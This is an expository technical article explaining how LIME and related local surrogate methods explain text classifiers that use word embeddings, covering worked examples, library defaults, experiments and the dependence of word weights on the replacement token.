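# LIME and other local surrogate explanations for text classifiers that use word embeddings

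## What do text classifiers read, and what is a local explanation?

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts to categories, such as spam or legitimate for emails and favourable or hostile for film reviews. The most accurate ones are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was classified as hostile. Local surrogate methods try to explain a single classification without looking inside the classifier. They run it on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple, readable model to its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a widely used method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME alters the text by removing words, and it produces a short list of words with a weight on each.

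Words are natural units for the person reading such a list, but modern classifiers compute with long vectors of numbers. Most of the difficulties with LIME on text come from this mismatch.

A text classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns the probability $f(x)$ that the text belongs to a given category. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives examples from film reviews. The classifier gives "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a probability of 0.91 for its correct label, positive. It gives "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only 0.18 for its correct label, negative, so it misclassifies this line. Because $f$ computes with numbers, the words must first be converted into numbers.

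### Bags of words

The simplest way to represent a text numerically is a list with one entry for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each entry is either 1 or 0, showing whether the word occurs in the text, or the number of times it occurs. This representation, called a bag of words, ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same list. The list often has 10,000 to 50,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. A common refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for words that appear in fewer of the collection's documents, so "the" gets little weight.

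A linear classifier on top of this gives each slot a weight, adds up the weights of the words present to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose training gives "good" a weight of 2 and "film" a weight of 0.1. Then "good film" scores 2.1, and the probability of a positive review is 0.89. Deleting "good" lowers the score to 0.1 and the probability to 0.52. The weight of 2 is easy to interpret because it belongs to one word and adds 2 to the score whenever that word is present.

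However, the classifier has no weight for a word that was missing from its training data. If "great" never appeared in the training reviews, "great film" also comes out at 0.52. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) notes that a system that treats words as indices in a vocabulary does not represent similarity between them.

### Word embeddings

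A word embedding is a dense vector of real numbers, often a few hundred long, that represents a word inside a model. Embeddings are based on the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi", a word most English readers don't know. A reader who sees it next to "garlic", "rice" and "salty", where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, can guess that it is a leafy green.

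Mikolov and colleagues at Google turned this into a training task, and their software, word2vec, made it possible to produce such vectors with little computation. One version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four words after it. Another predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. Training adjusts the vectors slightly after each wrong prediction. Words with similar neighbours have similar vectors after training on billions of words of text.

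Real embeddings are too long to print, but invented ones with two coordinates show how a classifier uses them. Let the classifier put a weight of 3 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second:

| Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8 |
| great | (0.7, 0.8) | 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.3 |
| film | (0.8, −0.6) | 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 |

The vectors for "good" and "great" are 0.22 apart, while those for "good" and "film" are 1.2 apart. If the classifier averages the scores of the words in a text, "good film" gets a score of 2.4 and a probability of 0.92, and "great film" gets 2.65 and 0.93. The classifier can score "great film" this way even if "great" never appeared in its training reviews, because it has learned a direction in the embedding space, (3, 4), and any word whose vector points that way raises the score.

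Words used in similar ways tend to be close together in such a space, even when their meanings differ. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) listed the nearest neighbours of "good" among word2vec's 300-dimensional vectors as "great", "bad", "terrific" and "decent". "Bad" is on the list because it fits into the same places in a sentence. When Kim let a classifier adjust the vectors while it trained on labelled film reviews, the neighbours became "nice", "decent", "solid" and "terrific". Word2vec's vectors improved accuracy even without that adjustment. Kim's network, which slides small pattern detectors over windows of three to five words, classified 86.8% of sentences correctly with them, compared with 82.7% when its word vectors started out random.

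With embeddings, a classifier's weights no longer correspond to individual words. If a linear classifier on a 300-dimensional embedding puts a weight of 3 on coordinate 147, that weight affects every word in the vocabulary, because every word has some value at that coordinate. In the toy vectors, the weight on the first coordinate adds 2.4 for both "good" and "film", so that coordinate can't be labeled "praise". Only the second coordinate distinguishes the two words.

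Coordinates can have meanings if someone designs them to. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described words by three ratings: how pleasant, how intense and how controlling. Jurafsky and Martin note that "heartbreak" is at (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) on such scales. A weight on the first number would be a weight on pleasantness. Word2vec is trained only to predict neighbouring words, and nothing ties any one coordinate to any one idea.

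### Contextual embeddings

Word2vec gives "good" the same vector in "a good film" and in "good grief", whereas a contextual embedding of the word also depends on the rest of the text. Contextual embeddings come from transformers, neural networks in which every layer recomputes the vector at each position using the vectors at the other positions. Many text classifiers build on BERT, a Google transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018).

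BERT first splits a text into tokens, the units it processes, each a word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so it splits rarer words into pieces. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing". Each token gets a starting vector from a table, and the model adds a vector for the token's position. Twelve layers then transform these vectors, each 768 numbers long; a larger version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The model learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds an output layer, which takes the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text, and trains the whole network on labelled examples. The larger BERT reached 94.9% accuracy on the two-way film-review task, compared with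 88.1% for Kim's best network.

In language models such as BERT, a word's vector depends on its context. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors that BERT and two other models produced for the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a dog running along a road and in another about a dog with bacon stuck to its back. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, after a correction for the tendency of all the vectors to point in similar directions. The vectors for words such as "the" and "of" varied among the most, although these words have few distinct meanings. In a classifier that uses contextual vectors, deleting "not" from "not bad" removes one token and also changes the vector for "bad".

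### Local and global explanations

A global explanation describes a classifier's behaviour on every input, while a local explanation covers a single prediction. The table of weights in a linear bag-of-words model is a global explanation, though few people would read 30,000 rows. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for local explanations of sentiment classifiers, because the vocabulary alone makes it hopeless to capture sentiment in a short set of rules, but one can still explain why "This is not bad." is classified as positive. In the paper's example, LIME explains this prediction by a neural network that reads sentence embeddings, and gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights. A positive weight for "bad" would be absurd as a global claim, but it is defensible for this sentence because the two words together produce the positive prediction.

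LIME is also model-agnostic. It treats the classifier as a black box, querying it for outputs without using its inner workings, so the same procedure runs on a bag-of-words model and on BERT. This is possible because LIME keeps the features in the explanation separate from the features in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a simple model trained on embeddings "is still uninterpretable", so they write the explanation in terms of which words are present, whatever vectors the classifier uses. They call such features an interpretable representation.

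### Fit, faithfulness and plausibility

A list of weighted words can be good in several respects, and the literature often runs them together. Surrogate fit is how closely the simple model reproduces the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues call it local fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the misfit as an average squared difference,

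$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[(g(X) - f(X))^2\right],$$

where $g$ is the surrogate and $X$ ranges over some chosen set of inputs. The choice matters. In an experiment on artificial two-dimensional data, Burger found an error of 0.109 close to the input under explanation and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The average looked better because only 4.3% of the sampled points lay close by.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) instead uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between two models' predictions, which is surrogate fit. Anyone with access to the classifier can compute fit, but nobody can observe a reasoning process directly. Researchers therefore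 test faithfulness by proxy, as Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. One common proxy is to delete the words an explanation highlights and measure how far the classifier's confidence drops.

A surrogate can match a model's predictions well and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race and wrongly indicate that a person was flagged for being black.

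Burger's results on census records support the same conclusion. When Burger changed how LIME's altered copies were drawn, by shuffling columns of the data, the surrogates' error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But the feature with the largest weight changed in 16 to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger drew a new sample of the same kind. The surrogates fit about equally well, so fit is no reason to prefer one ranking over another. These records were rows of attributes rather than texts, but building a surrogate for text also requires choosing how to draw the copies.

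An explanation can also look absurd but still be informative about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that no person would give as reasons. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier quite plausibly relied on it.

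The opposite failure, an explanation that looks sensible but is false, is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Sun measured a milder conflict between plausibility and faithfulness in a comparison of highlighted words, word pairs and phrase pairs. Phrase pairs did best on most measures, but with them, closer agreement with human annotators' highlights came with a smaller drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted text was deleted.

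Every explanation loses something by simplifying, and people disagree about what follows from that. Where the stakes are high, Rudin would use models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin's claim that this usually reduces accuracy only slightly is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. The only such features in a film review are its words. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep the explanations and ask how faithful they are, for which models and on which inputs.

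LIME returns a weight for a word such as "good" even when the classifier reads embeddings and no single number inside it stands for that word. The weight may fit well and look sensible, but what does it measure, and does any other method measure something better?

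## How does LIME explain a prediction?

LIME makes thousands of copies of a text, removes a random selection of words from each, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on these copies. It uses the linear model's weights as the explanation.

### Two descriptions of one text

LIME represents each text in two ways. The original representation, $x$, is what the classifier computes with, such as a sequence of word embeddings. The interpretable representation, $x'$, is a list of ones, with one entry for each distinct word in the text. Changing an entry to 0 represents removing that word. A list of these zeros and ones is called a mask. For "This is not bad.", the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) represents the text without "not".

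LIME rebuilds a text from the remaining words and passes that text, rather than the mask, to the classifier. The classifier then converts the text into embeddings as usual.

In their companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues give practical reasons for explaining embedding models in words. If a developer replaces a bag-of-words classifier with one that uses embeddings, users don't have to learn to read a new kind of explanation. The developer can also compare the two models, which would be hard if one explanation listed words and the other listed coordinates. For the sentence "This is not bad.", the paper compares a logistic regression on single words with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time. Both explanations are bar charts over the same words.

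The paper also lists some drawbacks. A flexible model can use the same word differently depending on the words around it, so local explanations may be inconsistent with one another. Where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however good the approximation is.

### The objective

Given a text $x$, LIME looks for a simple model $g$ that behaves like the classifier $f$ on texts similar to $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the model that achieves the minimum in

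$$\min_{g \in G} \left[ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \right].$$

Here $G$ is the family of candidate models, such as linear models or decision trees. The function $\pi_x$ measures how close an altered text is to $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier's outputs, with errors on close texts counting for more. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of words with a non-zero weight in a linear model.

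Without $\Omega$, the best-fitting model might give a weight to every word in a long document, and few people would read them all. People vary a lot in how much complexity they tolerate. The companion paper cites one case in which people found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a mask and $w$ holds one weight per word. They set $\Omega$ to zero if at most $K$ words have non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise. LIME must then find the linear model with the smallest error among those that use at most $K$ words.

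### Sampling, weighting and fitting

LIME first chooses at random how many words to keep, then which ones. It rebuilds the altered text $z$ from the resulting mask $z'$, runs the classifier on it and records the output $f(z)$. Repeating this $N$ times produces a small training set whose inputs are masks and whose targets are the classifier's outputs. LIME does not use the text's true label, so it explains wrong predictions the same way as correct ones.

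Some of these texts are missing one word and others are missing nearly all of them. LIME weights each by its closeness to the original, using an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With a small bandwidth, only texts that are nearly identical to the original count, while with a large one the fit approaches a plain average over all the samples. The loss is the weighted sum of squared errors:

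$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2.$$

To choose the $K$ words, Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. Trying every set is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a strong penalty forces most weights to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until $K$ words have non-zero weights. It then discards the Lasso weights, because the penalty shrinks them, and fits new weights for those $K$ words by ordinary least squares.

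The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the training set. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees), even with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. The masks are random, so two runs on the same text can give different weights, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected the kernel to make LIME fairly robust to this noise.

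### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. With only two words there are four possible masks, so it is possible to query all of them and fit the linear model by hand. Let the classifier output 0.1 for "bad", 0.4 for "not" and 0.5 for the empty text. If all four texts count equally, the best linear fit is

$$g = 0.275 + 0.35 \cdot \text{not} + 0.05 \cdot \text{bad},$$

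where "not" and "bad" are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Text | Classifier | Linear fit | Classifier minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 0.675 | +0.225 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.625 | −0.225 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.325 | −0.225 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.275 | +0.225 |

Each word's weight is the average of its effects with and without the other word. Adding "bad" to a text that contains "not" raises the probability by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. Adding it to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. The average is 0.05, which is not close to either effect. "Not" raises the probability by 0.8 next to "bad" and lowers it by 0.1 on its own, for an average of 0.35.

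The linear model's output differs from the classifier's by 0.225 on every text. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces, is about 0.38. More samples would not help, because the fit already includes all four possible texts. The error arises because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present, which a sum of separate word weights cannot express. A third weight for the pair would make the fit exact, and some later surrogates include such interaction terms.

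The LSTM example in the companion paper shows a similar pattern, with positive weights for "not" and "bad". A reader who knows English can work out that the words act together, but the two bars would look the same if each word were mildly positive by itself.

LIME's weights are in units of probability, so a reader can use them to estimate how deleting words will change the classifier's output. A blog post distributed with the LIME Python library gives an example using a random forest of 500 trees that separated atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 92.4% accuracy. The forest gave one post a 0.57 probability of being atheist, and the explanation gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both weights from 0.57 gives 0.31, which is close to the forest's output after the two words were removed. The same arithmetic fails for "not bad", where subtracting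 the weight of "not" from the classifier's output of 0.9 predicts 0.55 for "bad" alone, but the classifier gives 0.1.

### Two limits the authors pointed out

"Not bad" is a small example of a problem that Ribeiro and colleagues raised in 2016. If a classifier is highly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered texts and showing the user that figure. The LIME library returns an R-squared with each explanation, and the documentation of ELI5, another Python library with a version of LIME, warns users not to trust an explanation whose surrogate predicts poorly. The companion paper also suggests adding words to the surrogate until the fit is good enough, or showing an explanation only when it is accurate. Adding words can't improve the fit for "not bad", because both words are already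 in the surrogate.

The other limit comes from the interpretable representation. For images, LIME hides patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Hiding some patches leaves the others sepia, so no list of patches can explain the label. A spam filter that flags messages written entirely in capitals would raise the same difficulty for text. Removing any word leaves the others in capitals, and LIME has no feature for "written in capitals" that it could give a weight.

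### The library's defaults

The library's default settings for text differ from the procedure in the paper at almost every step:

| Step | 2016 paper | Library default for text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 15,000 in the main experiments | 5,000, including the original |
| Distance | Cosine, between original and altered input | Cosine, between masks, times 100 |
| Kernel | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | Square root of the same formula, with $\sigma = 25$ |
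| Choice of words | Lasso | Fit on all words, keep the 10 largest weights |
| Final fit | Least squares, no intercept | Ridge regression with an intercept |

Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights, which pulls them towards zero without setting any exactly to zero. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the library instead chooses them one at a time, each time adding the word that most improves the fit. Lasso is still an option.

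The library's change to the distance matters most for embedding models. In the paper's formula, $D$ compares the original input with the altered one, so it could be a distance between embeddings. The library compares masks instead. If a text has $d$ distinct words and a copy keeps $k$ of them, the cosine distance is $1 - \sqrt{k/d}$, whichever words they are. The embeddings don't affect this distance, so removing "not" from a review gives the same value as removing "the", even if one removal barely changes the classifier's vectors and the other changes them completely.

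Multiplying the distance by 100 puts it on the same scale as the bandwidth. A copy missing a tenth of its words then gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. LIME chooses the number of words to remove uniformly at random, from one to all of them, so the average copy is missing slightly more than half. For a text of 100 distinct words, only about one copy in 100 is missing just one word. LIME's local neighbourhood therefore consists largely of texts missing many of their words, although the kernel reduces the influence of those missing the most.

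*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for the weights that these defaults produce, leaving aside the selection of words.

The library's default settings also change the explanation for "not bad". The library always removes at least one word from each random copy, so about half of the 4,999 copies are empty, a quarter contain only "not", and a quarter contain only "bad". The full text appears once. The kernel gives each empty copy a weight of only 0.0003, so the single-word copies dominate the fit. With the same four classifier outputs, the surrogate's weights are about 0.26 for "not" and −0.04 for "bad", and it predicts 0.37 for "not bad", compared with the classifier's 0.9. "Bad" now counts against a positive review, although the classifier hasn't changed. The ridge penalty causes the change of sign; without it, the weight for "bad" would be about 0.09.

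As an extreme case, suppose the text is "This is not bad." and only "not" and "bad" affect the classifier's prediction. With its default settings, LIME then gives "not" a weight of about 0.48 and "bad" about 0.18, both positive, as in the LSTM's explanation. It also gives "This" and "is" about −0.07 each, although the classifier ignores them. Copies that keep both "not" and "bad" have usually lost "This" or "is", so some of the interaction between "not" and "bad", which the linear model can't express, ends up in the weights of the ignored words.

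The LIME library treats each unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as a word. Punctuation always stays in the altered texts and never gets a weight. The apostrophe splits "don't" into two features, "don" and "t", which LIME can remove separately. The library is also case-sensitive, so "Good" and "good" are different features.

By default, LIME treats a word that occurs several times as a single feature and removes every occurrence at once. The `bow` (bag of words) option controls this. According to LIME's reference documentation, users should turn it off only if the classifier uses word order, as transformers do. With the option off, each occurrence has its own weight, and LIME replaces a removed word with a placeholder instead of closing the gap. The default placeholder is the nonsense string "UNKWORDZ", but users can supply another, such as the mask symbol used in BERT's training.

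Other LIME software uses different settings. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the original LIME library, keeps the 5,000 samples and the bandwidth of 25 but turns off the `bow` option. ferret masks tokens by default. Interpreto uses only 100 altered texts and perturbs each word with probability 0.5. It also fits the surrogate to the classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities, so the weights can't be added to or subtracted from a probability. Two studies that report results for "LIME" may therefore have queried the classifier on quite different texts and fitted the surrogate to different quantities.

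### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They used the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting", and trained a second version after manually removing many features that would not generalise. To test both on new data, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
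|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the original classifier, which was only slightly better than a coin toss on the web pages. The researchers then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker looked at both classifiers' explanations for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation, and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. The 100 workers in each condition were good at picking the cleaned classifier, but they did better with LIME than with a greedy baseline, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes.

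The choice of posts mattered as well. Ribeiro and colleagues compared random posts with posts chosen by a procedure that they call submodular pick. It computes an importance for each word $j$ from its weights $W_{ij}$ in the explanations of many posts $i$:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

It then picks posts one at a time, each time taking the post whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Workers who saw these posts identified the better classifier more often than those who saw random ones.

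In another experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words, once for each person, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After a third round there were 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know about those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, each chain of three workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

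The original classifier had flaws that a list of words exposes well. "Host" and "Re" are plainly irrelevant to religion, and a developer can delete them from the training data. Deleting the headers did not fix the classifier completely, because it then relied on the names of prolific posters, which would not generalise either. Even the cleaned version reached only 69.0% on the web pages. The classifier also used single words as its features, so these experiments provide little evidence about how people would fare with an embedding model, where a flaw may not be tied to particular words.

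In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including one wolf labelled a husky and one husky labelled a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then asked again after showing them the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from a second look, though probably not most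 of it.

### Experiments with known answers

The experiments with people show that LIME's explanations can be useful, but not whether they are correct. To test correctness, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers whose important features they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, restricting each model to at most ten words for any one review. They then used each explanation method to select ten words per review and measured what share of the important words it found. LIME's average recall was over 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. The greedy baseline did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

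This result is good evidence that LIME's sampling and fitting work when the classifier's features are words. Removing "excellent" from a review changes one input of a bag-of-words model from 1 to 0, so LIME's interpretable features are the same as the model's features. The test provides no evidence about embedding models. The recall script in *lime experiments*, a copy of the experiment code, accepts only the logistic regression and the decision tree.

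A different test, which measured whether explanations help simulated users recognize when to distrust a prediction, did include an embedding model. The model was a random forest of 1,000 trees whose input was the average of a review's word2vec vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues called it "impossible to interpret without a technique like LIME". They randomly marked a quarter of the words as untrustworthy, as if those words were header text or leaked labels. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing these words from the review changed it. With LIME, a simulated user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words in the explanation and distrusted the classifier's prediction if this changed the surrogate's prediction.

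The scores below are F1 scores, out of 100, for the embedding forest. F1 combines the share of trustworthy predictions that the user accepted with the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy.

| Explanation method | Book reviews | DVD reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| Parzen | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Greedy removal | 45.0 | 46.6 |
| Random words | 14.7 | 14.5 |

The Parzen method approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and uses that function's slope as the explanation. On the embedding forest, LIME scored only 1.9 points higher than Parzen on both sets of reviews, its narrowest lead over Parzen on any of the four classifiers tested. For logistic regression on book reviews, the lead was 12.6 points. Greedy removal and random words scored low partly because of the simulation's rules. Neither method gives weights to subtract, so the simulated user distrusted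 any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used a simulation to test whether explanations could help a user identify the better of two classifiers. They added ten artificial words to the reviews. These words were linked to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user marked the artificial words that appeared in explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on them. The user chose the better forest more often with LIME and submodular pick than with any other combination, and only slightly more often than chance with Parzen.

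The 96% for the embedding forest is harder to interpret than the 90% recall. The test's definition of an untrustworthy prediction and LIME's surrogate are both based on the effects of removing words, so a high score shows that LIME can predict how deletion changes the forest's output. Ribeiro and colleagues could not check the explanations against the words the forest used, as they had done for the sparse models, because its trees split on coordinates of an averaged vector rather than on words.

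## What do LIME's word weights measure when the model reads embeddings?

When a classifier reads embeddings, LIME's weight on a word measures how much the output changes when the text contains that word rather than its replacement. The weight therefore depends on the replacement, and two users who replace removed words differently can get opposite signs from the same classifier. A little algebra shows this exactly for a classifier that averages word vectors. The theory for attention, which transformers use to mix information between words, covers only a small one-layer network.

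### A classifier that averages word vectors

Suppose a text has $T$ words, all different, with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$. The classifier averages these vectors and takes the dot product of the average with a fixed direction $u$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u \cdot e_t.$$

The score of word $t$ is $u \cdot e_t$. The toy classifier that gave "good film" a score of 2.4 uses these word scores, with $u = (3, 4)$.

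Now let LIME replace each removed word with a token whose vector is $h$. Position $t$ contributes $u \cdot e_t$ if the mask entry $z_t$ is 1 and $u \cdot h$ if it is 0, so the output for a mask $z$ is

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ z_t\, u \cdot e_t + (1 - z_t)\, u \cdot h \right] = u \cdot h + \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t\, \frac{u \cdot (e_t - h)}{T}.$$

This is a linear function of the mask, which is the form LIME's surrogate has. Apart from a slight shrinkage due to the ridge penalty, the fit recovers it exactly, with an intercept of $u \cdot h$ and a weight for word $j$ of

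$$w_j = \frac{u \cdot (e_j - h)}{T}.$$

The bandwidth makes no difference, and neither does the number of samples once there are enough different masks to determine the weights.

For example, the three words in "the good film" score 0, 2 and 0, and the whole text scores 0.67. The table shows the equal-weight fit to all eight masks for four ways of removing a word. The fit for plain deletion uses an assumed score of 0 for the empty text.

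| What replaces a removed word | the | good | film | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token with score 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| A token with score 1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| A token with score 2 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 1 |
| Nothing (plain deletion) | −0.33 | 1.17 | −0.33 | 0.85 |

The surrogate reproduces the classifier's output on every mask with any of the three tokens, but the explanations differ. Whether "the" gets a negative weight depends on the token, and "good" gets no weight if the token scores as high as "good" does. Surrogate fit therefore can't be used to choose among the explanations.

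If every word occurs once, changing the replacement token shifts all the weights by the same amount, so the words keep their order from most positive to most negative. But LIME tends to select the words with the largest positive or negative weights, so the words it shows can change. With a replacement token that scores 2, a user who asked for two words would see "the" and "film", both marked as evidence against a favourable review.

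A score of 0 has no special status in a model that averages, so a replacement token with that score is not necessarily neutral. If we add 1 to the score of every word and of the replacement token, then subtract 1 from the final output, the classifier gives the same output as before on every text, but a word that had a score of 0 now has a score of 1. Only differences between scores affect the output, so a word's contribution can only be stated relative to something else. LIME compares the word with the replacement token. To check whether that token is neutral for a given classifier, a user can run the classifier on a text made up entirely of replacement tokens. The output is the surrogate's intercept, $u \cdot h$, and if it is far from the decision boundary, the token is not neutral.

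Plain deletion makes a different comparison. Deleting "the" raises the score of "the good film" from 0.67 to 1, because "good" then makes up half of the text instead of a third. In general, deleting word $j$ from the full text lowers the score by

$$\frac{u \cdot e_j - \bar{s}}{T - 1},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the words in the text. So deletion compares each word with the rest of the text. In a rave review whose other words all score 2, a mildly favourable word with a score of 1 gets a negative weight. Some programs skip any string for which they have no vector, and with those, replacing a word with a nonsense string amounts to deleting it.

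LIME usually fits probabilities rather than scores. The logistic function that converts scores into probabilities is curved, so the surrogate no longer fits exactly, and weights shrink when the rest of the text pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. But the function always increases, so a word that scores higher than the replacement token still raises the probability wherever it appears.

### Do the weights settle down with more samples?

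Most classifiers are not linear in the mask, so their LIME weights depend on which masks LIME draws. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. They were writing about classifiers that read TF-IDF vectors, but their proof assumes only that the outputs are bounded, as probabilities are, so it also covers classifiers that read embeddings. The proof does not cover LIME's selection of words.

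For a text with $d$ distinct words and a classifier whose output never exceeds $M$ in size, all the weights together are within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limits with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if the number of samples $n$ is at least of the order of

$$\max\left\{ M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2} \right\} \frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the bandwidth, scaled so that the library's default of 25 becomes 0.25. With that default and a review of 29 distinct words, the bound exceeds $10^{82}$ altered texts, whereas LIME uses 5,000, so the bound is useless for deciding how many samples a user needs.

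The experiments are more encouraging. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on the same Yelp review with default settings, and the weights clustered tightly around the predicted limits. With only 50 samples, the weights varied widely. They suspect the ninth power is an artefact of the proof, and results were no worse for a review with 52 distinct words than for one with 29. These tests used small decision trees and linear models, so they don't show that the default 5,000 samples are enough for a transformer.

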